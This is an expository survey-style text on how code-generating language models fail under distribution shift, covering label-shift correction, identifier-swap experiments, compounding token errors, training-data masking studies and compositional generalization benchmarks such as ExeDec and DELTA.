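The firm whose staff want unusually many database queries is a case of label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to measure such a shift without knowing the correct answers for the new inputs. In their example, a clinic trains a pneumonia detector when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, and months later the detector finds it in 5% of patients. The true rate may not be 5%, because the detector makes mistakes, but the clinic can correct the estimate by using the training data to measure how often the detector makes each kind of mistake.

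The same calculation works for requests. Suppose a classifier sorts requests by whether they need a query or a script. In training, each kind made up half of the requests, and the classifier correctly labeled 90% of the query requests and 80% of the script requests. If a share q of the requests in use need a query, the classifier will label 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) of all requests as queries. If it labels 76% that way, q must be 0.8. Query requests then get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and script requests get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

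With k labels, there are k such equations, which Lipton and colleagues write as

μ = C w, so w = C⁻¹ μ

Here μ_i is the share of inputs in use that the classifier labels i, and w_j is label j's share of inputs in use divided by its share of training examples. The entry C_ij of the confusion matrix C is the share of all training examples that have correct label j and that the classifier labels i.

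The method's assumptions are doubtful if each whole program is a label. It assumes that every label in use also occurs in training, but most programs that people ask for are new. It also assumes that C has an inverse, which requires the classifier to tell the labels apart. If people describe filter-then-sort and sort-then-filter in the same way, the classifier can't distinguish these two equivalent programs from the prompt, so their columns in C are proportional and C has no inverse.

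The remaining assumption is label shift itself, that the prompts for a given program stay the same. Like Moreno-Torres and colleagues, Lipton and colleagues associate label shift with cases where labels cause inputs. Some training data for code fits this pattern, such as a description written after the function is finished. But a user's request leads to the program, which suggests covariate shift.

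Rare labels are a problem even when the assumptions hold. The error bound for w grows with the number of labels and with 1/σ², where σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C. For a perfect classifier, σ is the frequency of the rarest label. If that label makes up one in 1,000 training examples, the theorem applies only to training sets of more than about 1.7 billion examples. This minimum roughly quadruples each time the rarest label becomes half as common, though much smaller sets may work in practice.

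Grouping programs by algorithm partly solves the problem. With 20 groups, such as sorting, graph search and date handling, the training data contains many examples of each, and the confusion matrix has only 400 entries. Programs that filter then sort can share a group with programs that sort then filter. A developer could then detect a rise in demand for date handling without reading any programs from deployment.

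The repair assumes that the mix of prompts within each group stays the same. If training requests about dates were mostly about formatting, but requests after deployment are mostly about time zones, the group's weight can be badly wrong, and its old failure rate is a poor guide to the new requests. Smaller groups make this less likely but bring back the problem of rare and near-identical labels. Every program in a group also gets the same weight, so the correction can't be used to predict which of them will fail.

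### When one word changes the answer

Many of the theorems behind the first view assume that nearby inputs have similar answers. For programs, one version of this assumption is

|c(x, y) − c(x′, y)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)^α

where d is the distance between two prompts, α is the smoothness and L is a constant. Take two 500-word prompts that differ in one word, so that one asks for customers aged "over" 18 and the other for those aged "under" 18. Let d be the share of words that differ, which is 0.002. A program that is right for one prompt is wrong for the other, so the left side is 1, and with α = 1, L must be at least 500. But two different prompts of this length are always at least 0.002 apart. With L = 500, the condition allows any two of them to have opposite answers, and therefore rules out nothing.

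Conversely, consistently renaming a program's variables changes much of its text without changing its behaviour, yet models can respond differently to the renamed version. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) describes a tension between using informative names and giving the same answer whatever the names are.

A defender of smoothness can reply that counting words is a poor way to measure distance. A model might represent "over 18" and "under 18" as far apart and two renamed copies of a program as close together, and the theorems could then apply to the model's representations. An experiment on identifier swaps tested whether models respond to a small but decisive change. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 Python functions from public repositories and put one extra line before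 each, such as

len, print = print, len

After this line, "len" prints its input and "print" returns the length of its input. The rest of the prompt was the function's first line and its description. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model assigned to two continuations: the original code, which was now wrong, and the same code with the two names swapped, which was right.

All the text-completion models, including GPT-3, Codex and Meta's OPT, preferred the wrong code every time. Larger GPT-3 and OPT models preferred it more strongly than smaller ones. Chat models had to choose between the two programs, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. OpenAI's chat models, including GPT-4, chose the right one less than 4% of the time, and Anthropic's did so 10% to 18% of the time.

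Measured by shared text, these prompts had thousands of close neighbours in training, and the models probably failed because those neighbours all supported the wrong answer. In the taxonomy, the swap is a covariate shift, because Python's rules are the same and only an unusual kind of prompt has become more common. If a model ignores the first line, however, the swap is indistinguishable from concept shift, because a familiar request now needs a different program.

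Later models do much better on a related task. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the formal rules of a small C-like language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. One condition swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that "+" meant subtraction. Another replaced the operators and keywords with unfamiliar symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with one of the paper's two sets of rules.

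| Model | Programs | Normal meanings | Exchanged meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step | Written by people | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| o3-mini | Written by people | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | Written by people | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Written by people | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| GPT-5-mini | Randomly generated | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Randomly generated | 69 | 26 | 49 |

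Exchanged symbols did more harm than unfamiliar ones for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro on the programs written by people. If rarity alone caused the errors, unfamiliar symbols should have done at least as much harm, so the result suggests that old associations interfere with the new rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly overcame these associations on short programs (median 19 lines) but not on the random programs (median about 790 lines). Whether a model can overcome them therefore seems to depend on the difficulty of the task.

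Predicting a program's result is a different skill from writing a program, so this doesn't directly repeat the identifier-swap experiment. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) made the task easier by asking models only whether a program would run or break a rule, and which rule it would break. The open models tested still performed especially poorly when symbols had new meanings.

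### Errors in the model's own text

A code generator writes one token at a time, and its input for each token is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. During ordinary training, the earlier tokens come from programs that people wrote. In use, they come from the model and may contain mistakes that were rare in the training data. This is covariate shift if x includes the text so far, but Q then depends on the model, so the prompts alone are not enough to calculate the density ratio. The shift occurs even when the prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

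If each token counts as a step, the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps gives long programs a low chance of being right. With a 0.999 chance of getting each token right and no repairs, a 500-token program is right with probability 0.999^500, or about 0.61. For 2,000 tokens, the probability is 0.999^2000, or about 0.14.

The calculation assumes that one error does not make the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied learners that copy an expert's actions, such as steering a car, where a small mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never faced. They give a bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the number of steps. A short argument shows where the square comes from. Let ε be the chance of an error at each of T steps, as long as the learner has made no earlier error. The first error happens at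 step t with probability at most ε, and in the worst case every step from t onwards is then wrong, which makes T − t + 1 wrong steps. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε T(T + 1)/2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 500, the bound is about 125 wrong tokens, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors didn't cause further errors. With T = 2,000, the bound is 2,001, which is more than the number of tokens in the program.

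The square matters less for programs than for steering, because a program that fails its tests has a loss of 1 whether it contains one wrong token or a hundred. A program's chance of containing any error is at most εT, and this limit grows in proportion to length. For 500 tokens the limit is 50%, and the calculation with independent errors gave 39%.

The independence assumption can also make the forecast too pessimistic. Suppose half of all 2,000-token programs are routine, with no risk of error, and the other half have an error rate of 0.002 per token. The average error rate is still 0.001, but about 51% of the programs are correct, rather than the 14% that independence predicts. And because a prompt has many correct programs, a token that no programmer would have chosen may not be an error.

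Self-correction weakens both results further. If a model finds and repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.0001 per token, and the chance that a 2,000-token program is correct rises from 14% to 82%. The quadratic bound assumes a learner never recovers. If it always returns to a familiar situation within 20 steps, each new error leads to at most 20 wrong steps, and the bound for 2,000 tokens falls from 2,001 wrong steps to about 40.

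Models can learn this kind of recovery through training. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of interaction, and reinforcement learning on a model's own programs has a similar effect because the model trains on the kinds of text it produces. Feedback from running the program also helps. When Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed visible test and let them try again, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 68.0%. Its success rate on the visible tests rose more, from 50.0% to 79.3%, so some repairs passed the visible test without making the program correct.

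## Removing one kind of program from the training data

Researchers can test the first view directly by masking, which means deleting one kind of program from the training data and then testing the model on that kind. Every deleted kind has an infinite density ratio, so the first view in its strict form gives no reason to expect one deletion to cause more failures than another.

### Masking by length, syntax and meaning

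*SIMSCOOD* (Hajipour, Yu and colleagues, 2022; revised 2023) masked the fine-tuning data of four models already pre-trained on code: GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 (220 million parameters), CodeT5+ (770 million) and Code Llama (13 billion). The tasks were text-to-code, in which a model writes a function from a description, and code refinement, in which it corrects a buggy function. The paper used GraphCodeBERT only for refinement.

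Each mask removed about 3% of the fine-tuning data. For length, the researchers ranked programs by number of tokens and deleted one of five narrow bands. Three bands lay in the middle of the range, so the model had to interpolate between shorter and longer programs. The other two were the shortest 3% and the longest 3%, so the model had to extrapolate. For syntax, they deleted every program containing a certain language element, such as "else" in text-to-code or a "while" loop in refinement. For semantics, they used the CodeT5+ encoder to turn each program into a vector, grouped the vectors into 35 clusters and deleted the programs in one cluster. One cluster consisted of functions that set a property, and another of functions that join strings.

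The score was exact match, the share of outputs identical to the reference program token by token. Hajipour and colleagues divided it by the score of the same model fine-tuned on all the data, so a result of 60% means the model was 60% as accurate as it was with the full data. This accounts for the difficulty of the masked programs, since a kind that is hard for every model also lowers the full-data score.

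On text-to-code, Code Llama retained 71.75% of its accuracy for length interpolation, 64.81% for syntax, 56.72% for semantics and 23.57% for length extrapolation. The table gives rounded figures for all the models. The first number in each cell is the percentage retained when the researchers masked the whole kind, and the second is the percentage after they restored half of the masked data. "Full" fine-tuning changes every weight in the model, while "low-rank" fine-tuning changes very few.

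| Task | Model | Fine-tuning | Length interpolation | Length extrapolation | Syntax | Semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-code | CodeT5 | Full | 54 / 87 | 0 / 29 | 16 / 94 | 32 / 38 |
| Text-to-code | CodeT5 | Low-rank | 67 / 104 | 25 / 55 | 35 / 100 | 51 / 72 |
| Text-to-code | CodeT5+ | Full | 50 / 76 | 5 / 77 | 48 / 67 | 40 / 66 |
| Text-to-code | CodeT5+ | Low-rank | 71 / 96 | 26 / 102 | 69 / 79 | 56 / 84 |
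| Text-to-code | Code Llama | Low-rank | 72 / 94 | 24 / 63 | 65 / 86 | 57 / 85 |
| Refinement | GraphCodeBERT | Full | 83 / 87 | 38 / 90 | 1 / 75 | 60 / 76 |
| Refinement | GraphCodeBERT | Low-rank | 88 / 94 | 74 / 90 | 2 / 78 | 69 / 84 |
| Refinement | CodeT5 | Full | 84 / 85 | 49 / 57 | 10 / 83 | 77 / 84 |
| Refinement | CodeT5 | Low-rank | 87 / 90 | 62 / 80 | 29 / 86 | 79 / 89 |
| Refinement | CodeT5+ | Full | 81 / 93 | 73 / 80 | 21 / 73 | 74 / 85 |
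| Refinement | CodeT5+ | Low-rank | 83 / 95 | 82 / 91 | 37 / 81 | 79 / 93 |
| Refinement | Code Llama | Low-rank | 82 / 88 | 58 / 86 | 44 / 88 | 70 / 89 |

The fine-tuning density was zero for every first number, yet these numbers range from 0 to 88, so the density ratio can't explain the differences between them. Counting nearby examples does better with length, because a band deleted from the middle still has slightly shorter and slightly longer programs next to it, while the longest programs have only shorter neighbours. Syntax and semantics have no equally obvious measure of distance. The poor extrapolation results give the third view little support, because they average the longest programs with the shortest.

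Restoring half of a masked kind changes the density ratio from infinite to finite. All the test programs belong to that kind, so its ratio is about 33 when it makes up 3% of training and about 66 when half of it is missing. For Code Llama on text-to-code, restoring half recovered 52% to 79% of the lost accuracy, depending on the kind. This fits the first view's prediction that a few examples of a missing kind help a lot. But with full fine-tuning, CodeT5 recovered 93% of its loss on syntax and only 8% on semantics, although the restored share was the same. Some of this difference is probably noise, since one model scored 104% after training on less data than the model it was compared with.

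### Masking the prompt or the program

In text-to-code, Hajipour and colleagues chose which examples to delete based on the program, which is the output. The descriptions that go with each remaining program stay the same, so this is close to label shift. But the deletion also changes what the model learns to write for a given description. If half of all programmers answer a request with a program that uses "else" and half don't, deleting the programs with "else" leaves only the answers without it. In refinement, they chose based on the buggy function, which is the input. The corrections for each remaining input stay the same, so this is a covariate shift.

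CodeT5, CodeT5+ and Code Llama give five comparisons between the tasks, counting the two types of fine-tuning separately. In all five, the model kept more of its performance on refinement than on the other task when the shift was in length or semantics, but less when it was in syntax. If the kind of shift decided the damage, models should do worse on the same task for every kind of shift.

Hajipour and colleagues think text-to-code is harder because the model has to turn ordinary language into an unfamiliar program. In refinement, the buggy function also supplies most of the answer. But that should help with syntax too, since the input already contains the masked element. The models did reproduce unseen elements more often in refinement than in text-to-code, but they matched fewer of the references. In one example, Code Llama replaced a "while" loop with "if" statements. The masked elements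 also differed between the tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of shift. A cleaner experiment would use a single task and mask its data in two ways, by prompt and by program.

### What pre-training had already covered

Defenders of the first view can reply that the density was never zero, because the pre-training data included plenty of "else" branches and only the fine-tuning data lacked them. They can then say the damage varies because pre-training covered some kinds of program better than others, or because fine-tuning made the model forget some more than others.

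The better results of low-rank fine-tuning fit this explanation, since a model that keeps its pre-trained weights presumably keeps more of what it learned in pre-training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes those weights, adds a correction BA to a weight matrix W, and trains only B and A. B has few columns, and A has equally few rows. If B has 16 columns, a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix gets 32,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. Hajipour and colleagues trained less than 1% as many weights as each model has. Full and low-rank fine-tuning gave similar accuracy when no data was missing, but low-rank fine-tuning retained more of it in all 20 comparisons with one kind of program fully masked. Models fine-tuned this way also produced more of the language elements that were missing from their fine-tuning data.

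The results for GraphCodeBERT also support this. The part of the model that reads code had been pre-trained, but the part that writes it started from scratch. The model retained only 1% or 2% of its accuracy on masked syntax, the worst syntax result in the study, but 83% or more on length interpolation. The differences between masked kinds therefore remain even when the part that writes code has not been pre-trained.

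Later work on other gaps in the final training stages also supports the reply. *SynthCoder* (2025), a code-completion system, had no C# in the data for its last training stages, but those stages still raised exact match on C# from 61.9% to 66.6% for one base model and from 61.5% to 64.4% for another. Both base models could already complete C#, so pre-training must have covered it.

How a model is trained can matter as much as what the data leaves out. *PreciseCoder* (2026) compared two forms of reinforcement learning for program repair, then tested the models on benchmarks outside that training. A 4-billion-parameter model initially scored 85.9% on CruxEval, which tests whether models can work out what short programs do. Its score fell to 64.6% after training with a reward based only on unit tests, but rose to 90.5% with a reward for precise repairs. Both methods improved the score of a 9-billion-parameter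 model.

Low-rank fine-tuning doesn't always have the advantage either. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), it lowered a reasoning model's scores on two competitive programming benchmarks more than full fine-tuning did. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found the same outside programming, with scores on unrelated benchmarks falling by an average of 6.0 points after low-rank fine-tuning and 4.7 after full fine-tuning. Freezing the old weights therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its old abilities.

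The reply also leaves the first view unable to predict the results, because if P includes the pre-training data, the density ratio for each masked kind of program is unknown. The first view can then only explain the results afterwards.

### Correct programs that don't match

Exact match counts a correct program as a failure if it differs from the reference by a single token. This is especially unfair to a model fine-tuned without examples of "else", because the model can often write the same function without using "else". For example, one description in the text-to-code task asks for a function that returns true if a view's layout runs from right to left. The reference program first checks the Android version, and its "else" branch returns false on old versions. Code Llama wrote one line that checks the layout. That line does what the description asks on newer versions, and the description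 doesn't mention old ones.

Hajipour and colleagues also report BLEU, which measures how much text the output shares with the reference. On text-to-code, Code Llama retains about 93% of its BLEU score for semantics, 87% for length interpolation, 86% for syntax and 57% for length extrapolation. Extrapolation is still the worst, but semantics moves from third place under exact match to first. Fully fine-tuned CodeT5 retains about 63% of its BLEU score on extrapolation, where it had no exact matches. Neither BLEU nor exact match measures how many of the programs would have worked.

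### New organizations and projects

Masks are artificial, and a firm that adopts a code generator is more likely to worry that its own code differs from public code. In *Exploring Distributional Shifts in Large Language Models for Code Analysis*, Arakelyan, Das and colleagues (2023) divided JavaScript functions by organization, project or folder. They gave each model a few examples, either from the same group as the test functions or from another group chosen at random, and compared the results. The density ratio is probably large for some functions but not infinite for all, because organizations write many similar functions.

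With eight examples in the prompt, Codex had a CodeBLEU score of 23.9 on functions from a new organization if the examples came from that organization, and 16.8 if they did not. CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow to BLEU. The difference was 7.1 points for organizations, 7.2 for projects and 8.9 for folders, possibly because functions in the same folder are the most similar.

For CodeT5, fully fine-tuned on 32 examples, the difference was only 2.0 points for organizations and 1.0 for folders. Arakelyan and colleagues suggest that writing code was so hard for this model that the shift made little difference to its scores. The difference for organizations was larger, at 4.8 points, when measured with a score based on shared sequences of characters.

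The most useful result for the first view came from searching the training data, which was drawn from other organizations, for the functions most similar to each test function. These functions often helped about as much as a few examples from the test function's own organization, and CodeT5 sometimes did better with them than with 32 examples from that organization. This suggests that similarity to the request matters more than who wrote the code. However, some of the retrieved functions were near-copies of the test functions, which would help any model that can copy.

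### Training from scratch and running the programs

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, avoided both pre-training and exact match. They trained small transformers from scratch on arithmetic programs with one input, x, and up to six operations such as addition, multiplication and sine. They listed about 7 million such programs and trained each model on a million of them. The model receives 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that fits them. Any program that gives the right output for all 1,000 inputs counts as correct.

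The researchers placed every program in two spaces. Programs are close in the first space if their outputs trace curves of a similar shape, and close in the second if their syntax trees contain similar pieces. For each space, the researchers trained a model on programs from the central 80%, then tested it on new programs from the centre and on programs from the outer 20%.

When the outer programs had unfamiliar behaviour, pass@1 was 13.1% both in the centre and outside it. When they had unfamiliar structure, it fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of about 30%. The relative drop was nearly as large with ten attempts per problem (from 41.6% to 30.5%), and a gap remained in larger models. The density ratio was infinite in both cases, but pass@1 fell only when the structure was unfamiliar. Pre-training and exact match therefore don't fully explain the uneven drops in performance that Hajipour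 and colleagues found.

This comparison has a weakness that theirs lacks, because the inner and outer programs solve different problems and the outer ones may be harder. If they are, length is probably not the reason, since success rates were roughly the same for short and long programs.

Composition equivalence may also have made the drop in performance look smaller, because a model could pass by writing a familiar program in place of the unfamiliar one. When Voigt and colleagues kept only the shortest program for each function, the relative drop for unfamiliar structures grew to about 56%. But this training set was a tenth of the size, and pass@1 was only 0.4% in the centre and 0.2% outside it.

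Another experiment masked no region and changed only how often different programs occurred. The test set sampled distinct functions equally often. A model trained on that same mix solved 19.3% of problems, while a model whose training programs were spread evenly over the space of behaviours solved 9.9%. Changing the frequencies within the support roughly halved the success rate, whereas deleting a whole region of behaviours did no measurable harm. The halving fits the first view, but on that view a finite density ratio should not do more damage than the infinite one created by deleting a region.

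The results fit the local version of the first view better. On the shifted test sets, the problems that models solved were on average closer to the nearest training program than the problems they failed. When training and test programs came from the same varied mix, almost every problem had a close neighbour in the training data, and distance no longer distinguished solved problems from failed ones.

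### Missing algorithms and invented languages

Retraining a large model without one kind of program is expensive. Zhao, Luo and colleagues instead used unlearning (*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, 2026), which is extra training that rewards a model for readable answers that reveal nothing about a chosen algorithm. They did this separately for 20 famous algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each model then had to solve programming problems that call for the missing algorithm, within a time limit that rules out slower methods. It could run and revise its code.

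Without hints, Gemma-4-12B's recovery rate ranged from 0% for nine algorithms to 99% for Huffman coding, a data compression method. The other two models never recovered those nine either. The results largely followed difficulty ratings from Luogu, a programming-practice site. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3, but none recovered any of the six rated 4 to 7. The exception among the easier algorithms was Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the majority item in a list with a single counter. It takes only a few lines, so an algorithm may be hard to recover because its idea is not obvious rather than because the program is long.

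This is good evidence for the third view, with two reservations. Unlearning doesn't fully remove an algorithm, which still showed up in 4% to 10% of the researchers' checks. Easier algorithms may also have more related algorithms left in the training data. When the prompt described the algorithm step by step, two of the models solved problems for all 20 algorithms at least some of the time, so they mostly lacked the idea rather than the ability to write the code.

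Models are much less likely to have seen problems in an invented language before. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the rules of Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game, gave them a new programming syntax and wrote 14 new families of problems. No model had trained on any of these families, but success still varied widely. Only GPT-5 scored much above zero on the medium families, and no model solved the hard ones. The researchers assigned these difficulty labels based on how well models did, so the labels don't show what made a family hard.

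Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every test problem in one family, even with 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on 742 other problems from the family raised its success rate to 100%. Rewarding only complete solutions had failed because the model never produced one, so Sun and colleagues first rewarded the share of tests passed and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The model needed data of the missing kind, but for about 450 further steps it solved fewer than 1% of the problems before its success rate rose suddenly.

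A model can also succeed with almost no relevant training. The language model in *Introducing talkie* was trained only on text written before 1931 (about 260 billion tokens, according to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*). Given some Python functions as examples in its prompt, it solved a few HumanEval problems at least once in 100 attempts. For one problem, it had to write a function to decode text, given the function that encodes it by shifting each letter five places. Its correct answer was the encoding function with a plus sign changed to a minus.

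## Combining known operations in new ways

Deleting every program with an "else" branch from the training data removes both a primitive and every combination that contains it. To test the second view, researchers instead keep all the primitives and hold out only some of their combinations.

### Five tests of composition

*Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022) described seven such tests for models that write programs, three of them about length. *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) applied five of them to two small languages, RobustFill and DeepCoder. RobustFill programs rearrange text, for example turning "TURING, Alan" into "Alan.Turing", and join their pieces end to end. DeepCoder programs work on lists of whole numbers, and each line applies one operation to the input or to an earlier result. The prompt contains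 only three or four example inputs with their outputs.

For DeepCoder, the researchers split the operations into two groups. One includes sort, reverse and sum. The other includes filter, count and Scanl1, which combines each list item with the result so far (with addition, this gives running totals). A program that filters a list and then sorts it therefore mixes the groups.

| Test | Programs in training | Programs in the test | Next result predicted | Next line written |
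|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new composition | All kinds | The same kinds | 55.8% | 98.9% |
| Longer programs | One to four lines | Five lines | 31.6% | 96.4% |
| Mixed groups | Operations from one group only | Operations from both groups | 38.0% | 94.3% |
| Switched order | One group first, then the other | The reverse order | 16.4% | 77.8% |
| New operation in a composition | Scanl1 only in one-line programs | Scanl1 in longer programs | 40.8% | 91.3% |
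| Added functionality | Scanl1 with subtraction or minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication or maximum | 40.3% | 60.0% |

The last two columns show how often ExeDec, Shi and colleagues' method, gets a single step right. ExeDec uses one model to predict what the data should look like after the next line and another to write a line meant to produce that result. The computer runs the line and adds its actual result to the data, and the process repeats until the output is correct.

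One test problem turns the list [5, −2, 1] and the number 2 into [3, 5]. ExeDec solved it in three steps, predicting each result before writing the line of code to produce it. It computed the running totals [5, 3, 4], kept the first two items, [5, 3], and sorted them into [3, 5]. This program mixes the two groups of operations, which no training program did. An ordinary transformer, which writes the whole program at once, also began with running totals but then continued with operations from the same group, as its training programs had. A version of ExeDec that writes line by line without predicting results made the same mistake. When the researchers supplied the running totals as the input, all three methods solved the rest, so the two that failed could do each part of the task but could not combine them.

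The table fits this pattern. Given the right intermediate result, the model that writes lines stayed above 90% when the programs were longer, mixed the groups or put Scanl1 into a composition. It fell to 60% when the line itself had to use Scanl1 in a new way. The figures for predicted results are low throughout because only the results in one reference solution count as right.

Shi and colleagues also compared the methods on complete programs, keeping ten candidates during the search. On familiar kinds of text problems, the transformer solved 90.9% and ExeDec solved 95.5%. Averaged over the five tests, these rates fell to 42.4% and 87.0%. On list problems, the transformer fell from 53.6% to 5.7% and ExeDec from 61.2% to 23.1%. A version of ExeDec without predicted results still reached 80.2% on text and 18.1% on lists, so most of ExeDec's advantage came from writing one line at a time and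 seeing its result.

The second view can explain why the transformer lost more on lists. The pieces of a text program don't affect one another, while each line of a list program may work on the result of an earlier one, so training has to cover more interactions. Stricter testing may also have contributed. For lists, the researchers searched for all the shortest solutions to each problem and kept the problem for the test only if all of those solutions were of the held-out kind. They didn't do this for text, where alternative solutions are less common.

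Google's PaLM 2, a large language model, also did worse on new compositions. With four worked examples in the prompt, it solved 25 of 200 list problems of the same kinds as the examples, but an average of only 3.2 of 200 in the five tests. ExeDec-style prompts raised these numbers to 46 and 8.4. The comparison slightly exaggerates the effect of new compositions, because the familiar problems included one-line programs and four of the five tests had none.

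### When a new sequence is an old function

Searching for alternative solutions matters because a model can pass a test of composition with a program it already knows. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* measures how much this inflates scores. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to output the result of applying a sequence of operations to a six-letter string, given the string and the operations' names. The models therefore carried out programs rather than writing them. A direct model learned only from final results, while a step-by-step model also learned to write out the result of each operation.

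In one version, each of the six operations was a random lookup table that replaced every letter with another, and no two sequences of operations computed the same function. Direct models learned the training sequences perfectly but scored 0% on unseen ones at every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect.

This zero is a problem for simple forms of the second view. Six operations, each used once, have 720 possible orders, and training contained 80% of them. A given ordered pair of adjacent operations occurs in 120 orders, and a given run of four occurs in six, so the training set almost certainly contained every pair and every run of four, yet the direct models still got nothing right. The formula of Abedsoltan and colleagues fits better, because it treats a task with hidden intermediate results as a single large step.

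In the other version, the operations were ordinary string functions, such as sorting the letters (sort), keeping only the vowels (filter) or returning the most frequent letter (mode). Direct models solved many unseen sequences, mainly because of composition equivalence. One pair to compare is filter, then mode, then sort, and mode, then sort, then filter. The strings have six different letters, so all the letters tie for most frequent and mode returns the alphabetically first one.

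For "planet", the first sequence keeps "ae", reduces it to "a" and leaves "a" unchanged. The second reduces "planet" to "a" first, and the filter keeps it. For "bridge", the first sequence keeps "ie" and returns "e", but the second picks "b", which the filter removes. The two sequences agree whenever the alphabetically first letter is a vowel (about 35% of random strings) and whenever there are no vowels (another 24%). A model that had learned only one sequence could therefore answer about 58% of questions about the other correctly.

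To control such overlap, the researchers grouped equivalent sequences into classes and varied the degree of sharing:

δ = (test sequences with an equivalent in training) / (all test sequences)

| δ | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy lagged well behind δ until most test sequences had an equivalent, and a single equivalent was often not enough. In a related experiment, the researchers created exact equivalents by adding a do-nothing operation to the lookup tables. Models had to see four or five members of an equivalence class before they could solve the others. Chang and colleagues' models also needed repeated evidence before they treated two fragments as interchangeable.

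"Equivalent" has a loose meaning here. Two sequences counted as equivalent if they gave the same output for at least 1% of 1,000 random strings, or if a chain of such matches connected them. When the researchers required 95% agreement instead, direct models scored 84% on test sequences with no equivalent in training. They attribute this score to weaker overlaps that the strict definition misses. That is plausible, but it means the models only needed to have seen functions that often gave the same answers, rather than the same function. A defender of the first view could describe this as distance, measured by how often two functions disagree.

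### Measuring a shift in coverage

The same experiments turn the idea of coverage into a number. Let p_j(i) be the share of training sequences that have operation i at position j, and q_j(i) the share of test sequences that do. For sequences of k operations, the shift in position-wise coverage is

D_pos = (1/k) Σ_j Σ_i q_j(i) ln[q_j(i)/p_j(i)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are equal. If sort comes first in 90% of training sequences and filter in the other 10%, and these shares are reversed in the test, the divergence at that position is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. The divergence is infinite if an operation appears in the test at a position where it never appeared in training. D_pair is the KL divergence between the shares of neighbouring pairs in the test and in training. The KL divergence is the average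 logarithm of the density ratio over the test data, so both measures apply the density ratio from the first view to the pieces from the second.

Accuracy fell steadily as D_pos grew, for direct models on the string functions and for step-by-step models on both kinds of operation. Skewed sampling also left fewer distinct sequences in training, as few as 50 instead of 360. Among models trained on equal numbers of distinct sequences, the effect of the coverage shift was smaller but still significant. With lookup tables, a shift in pairs had little effect on accuracy until some pairs were almost absent from training. The gradual decline in accuracy fits both the first view's account of thin data and the second view's account of missing pieces.

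Equivalences made the models more sensitive to such shifts. With string functions, step-by-step models often got the intermediate results wrong but the final answer right, so they had learned a shortcut instead of the operations. With lookup tables, which allow no shortcuts, a correct final answer always came with correct intermediate steps.

The researchers then tested Llama 3 8B, a pre-trained language model from 2024, on programs from LiveCodeBench. They chose nine functions, each with six implementations, and fine-tuned the model to predict what programs return for given inputs. Accuracy on the held-out implementations rose substantially when the fine-tuning data included other implementations of the same functions, but barely rose when the data contained only different functions. Replacing the function names with random strings made little difference, so the model wasn't just recognizing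 names.

This case study tests output prediction, not code generation. A model that has learned what a function returns can predict the output of a new implementation without following its code closely, but a code generator has to write the implementation. The implementations also differed in structure and libraries, so the researchers don't attribute the whole gain to equivalence.

### Learning to combine skills by trial and error

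Sun and colleagues studied composition in a model that could already program. Their benchmark, DELTA, includes problems in an invented puzzle language. On one family of these problems, reinforcement learning took Qwen3-4B from no successes in 128 attempts to 100%. The task in that family is to build a machine that accepts sequences of colours containing a given run, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

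Besides rewarding the share of tests passed, the researchers tried to get the model started with practice on other families. After some basic problems, one copy of the model practised matching colour patterns, while another practised reading colours as binary digits and comparing the number with a threshold. These two families were about equally hard for existing models. The copy that had practised patterns went on to master the target family almost completely, but the other copy's success rate stayed low. This supports the second view over the third, because practice of similar difficulty helped only when it shared parts with the target. In a harder family, even rewards for passing some of the tests never led to a complete solution.

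DELTA also includes tasks to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons and report the balls' positions at a given time. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on 1,000 basic problems from each of six families. Each family adds one feature, such as gravity, a rotating container or several balls.

| Test problems | Success after training |
|---|---|
| Basic problems from the same six families | 70–85% |
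| Easy variants (one step above basic) | 50–75% |
| Medium variants | 15–50% |
| Hard variants | Below 10% |
| Unseen combinations of features, such as gravity with a moving container | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion, such as a perfectly repeating path | Near 0% |

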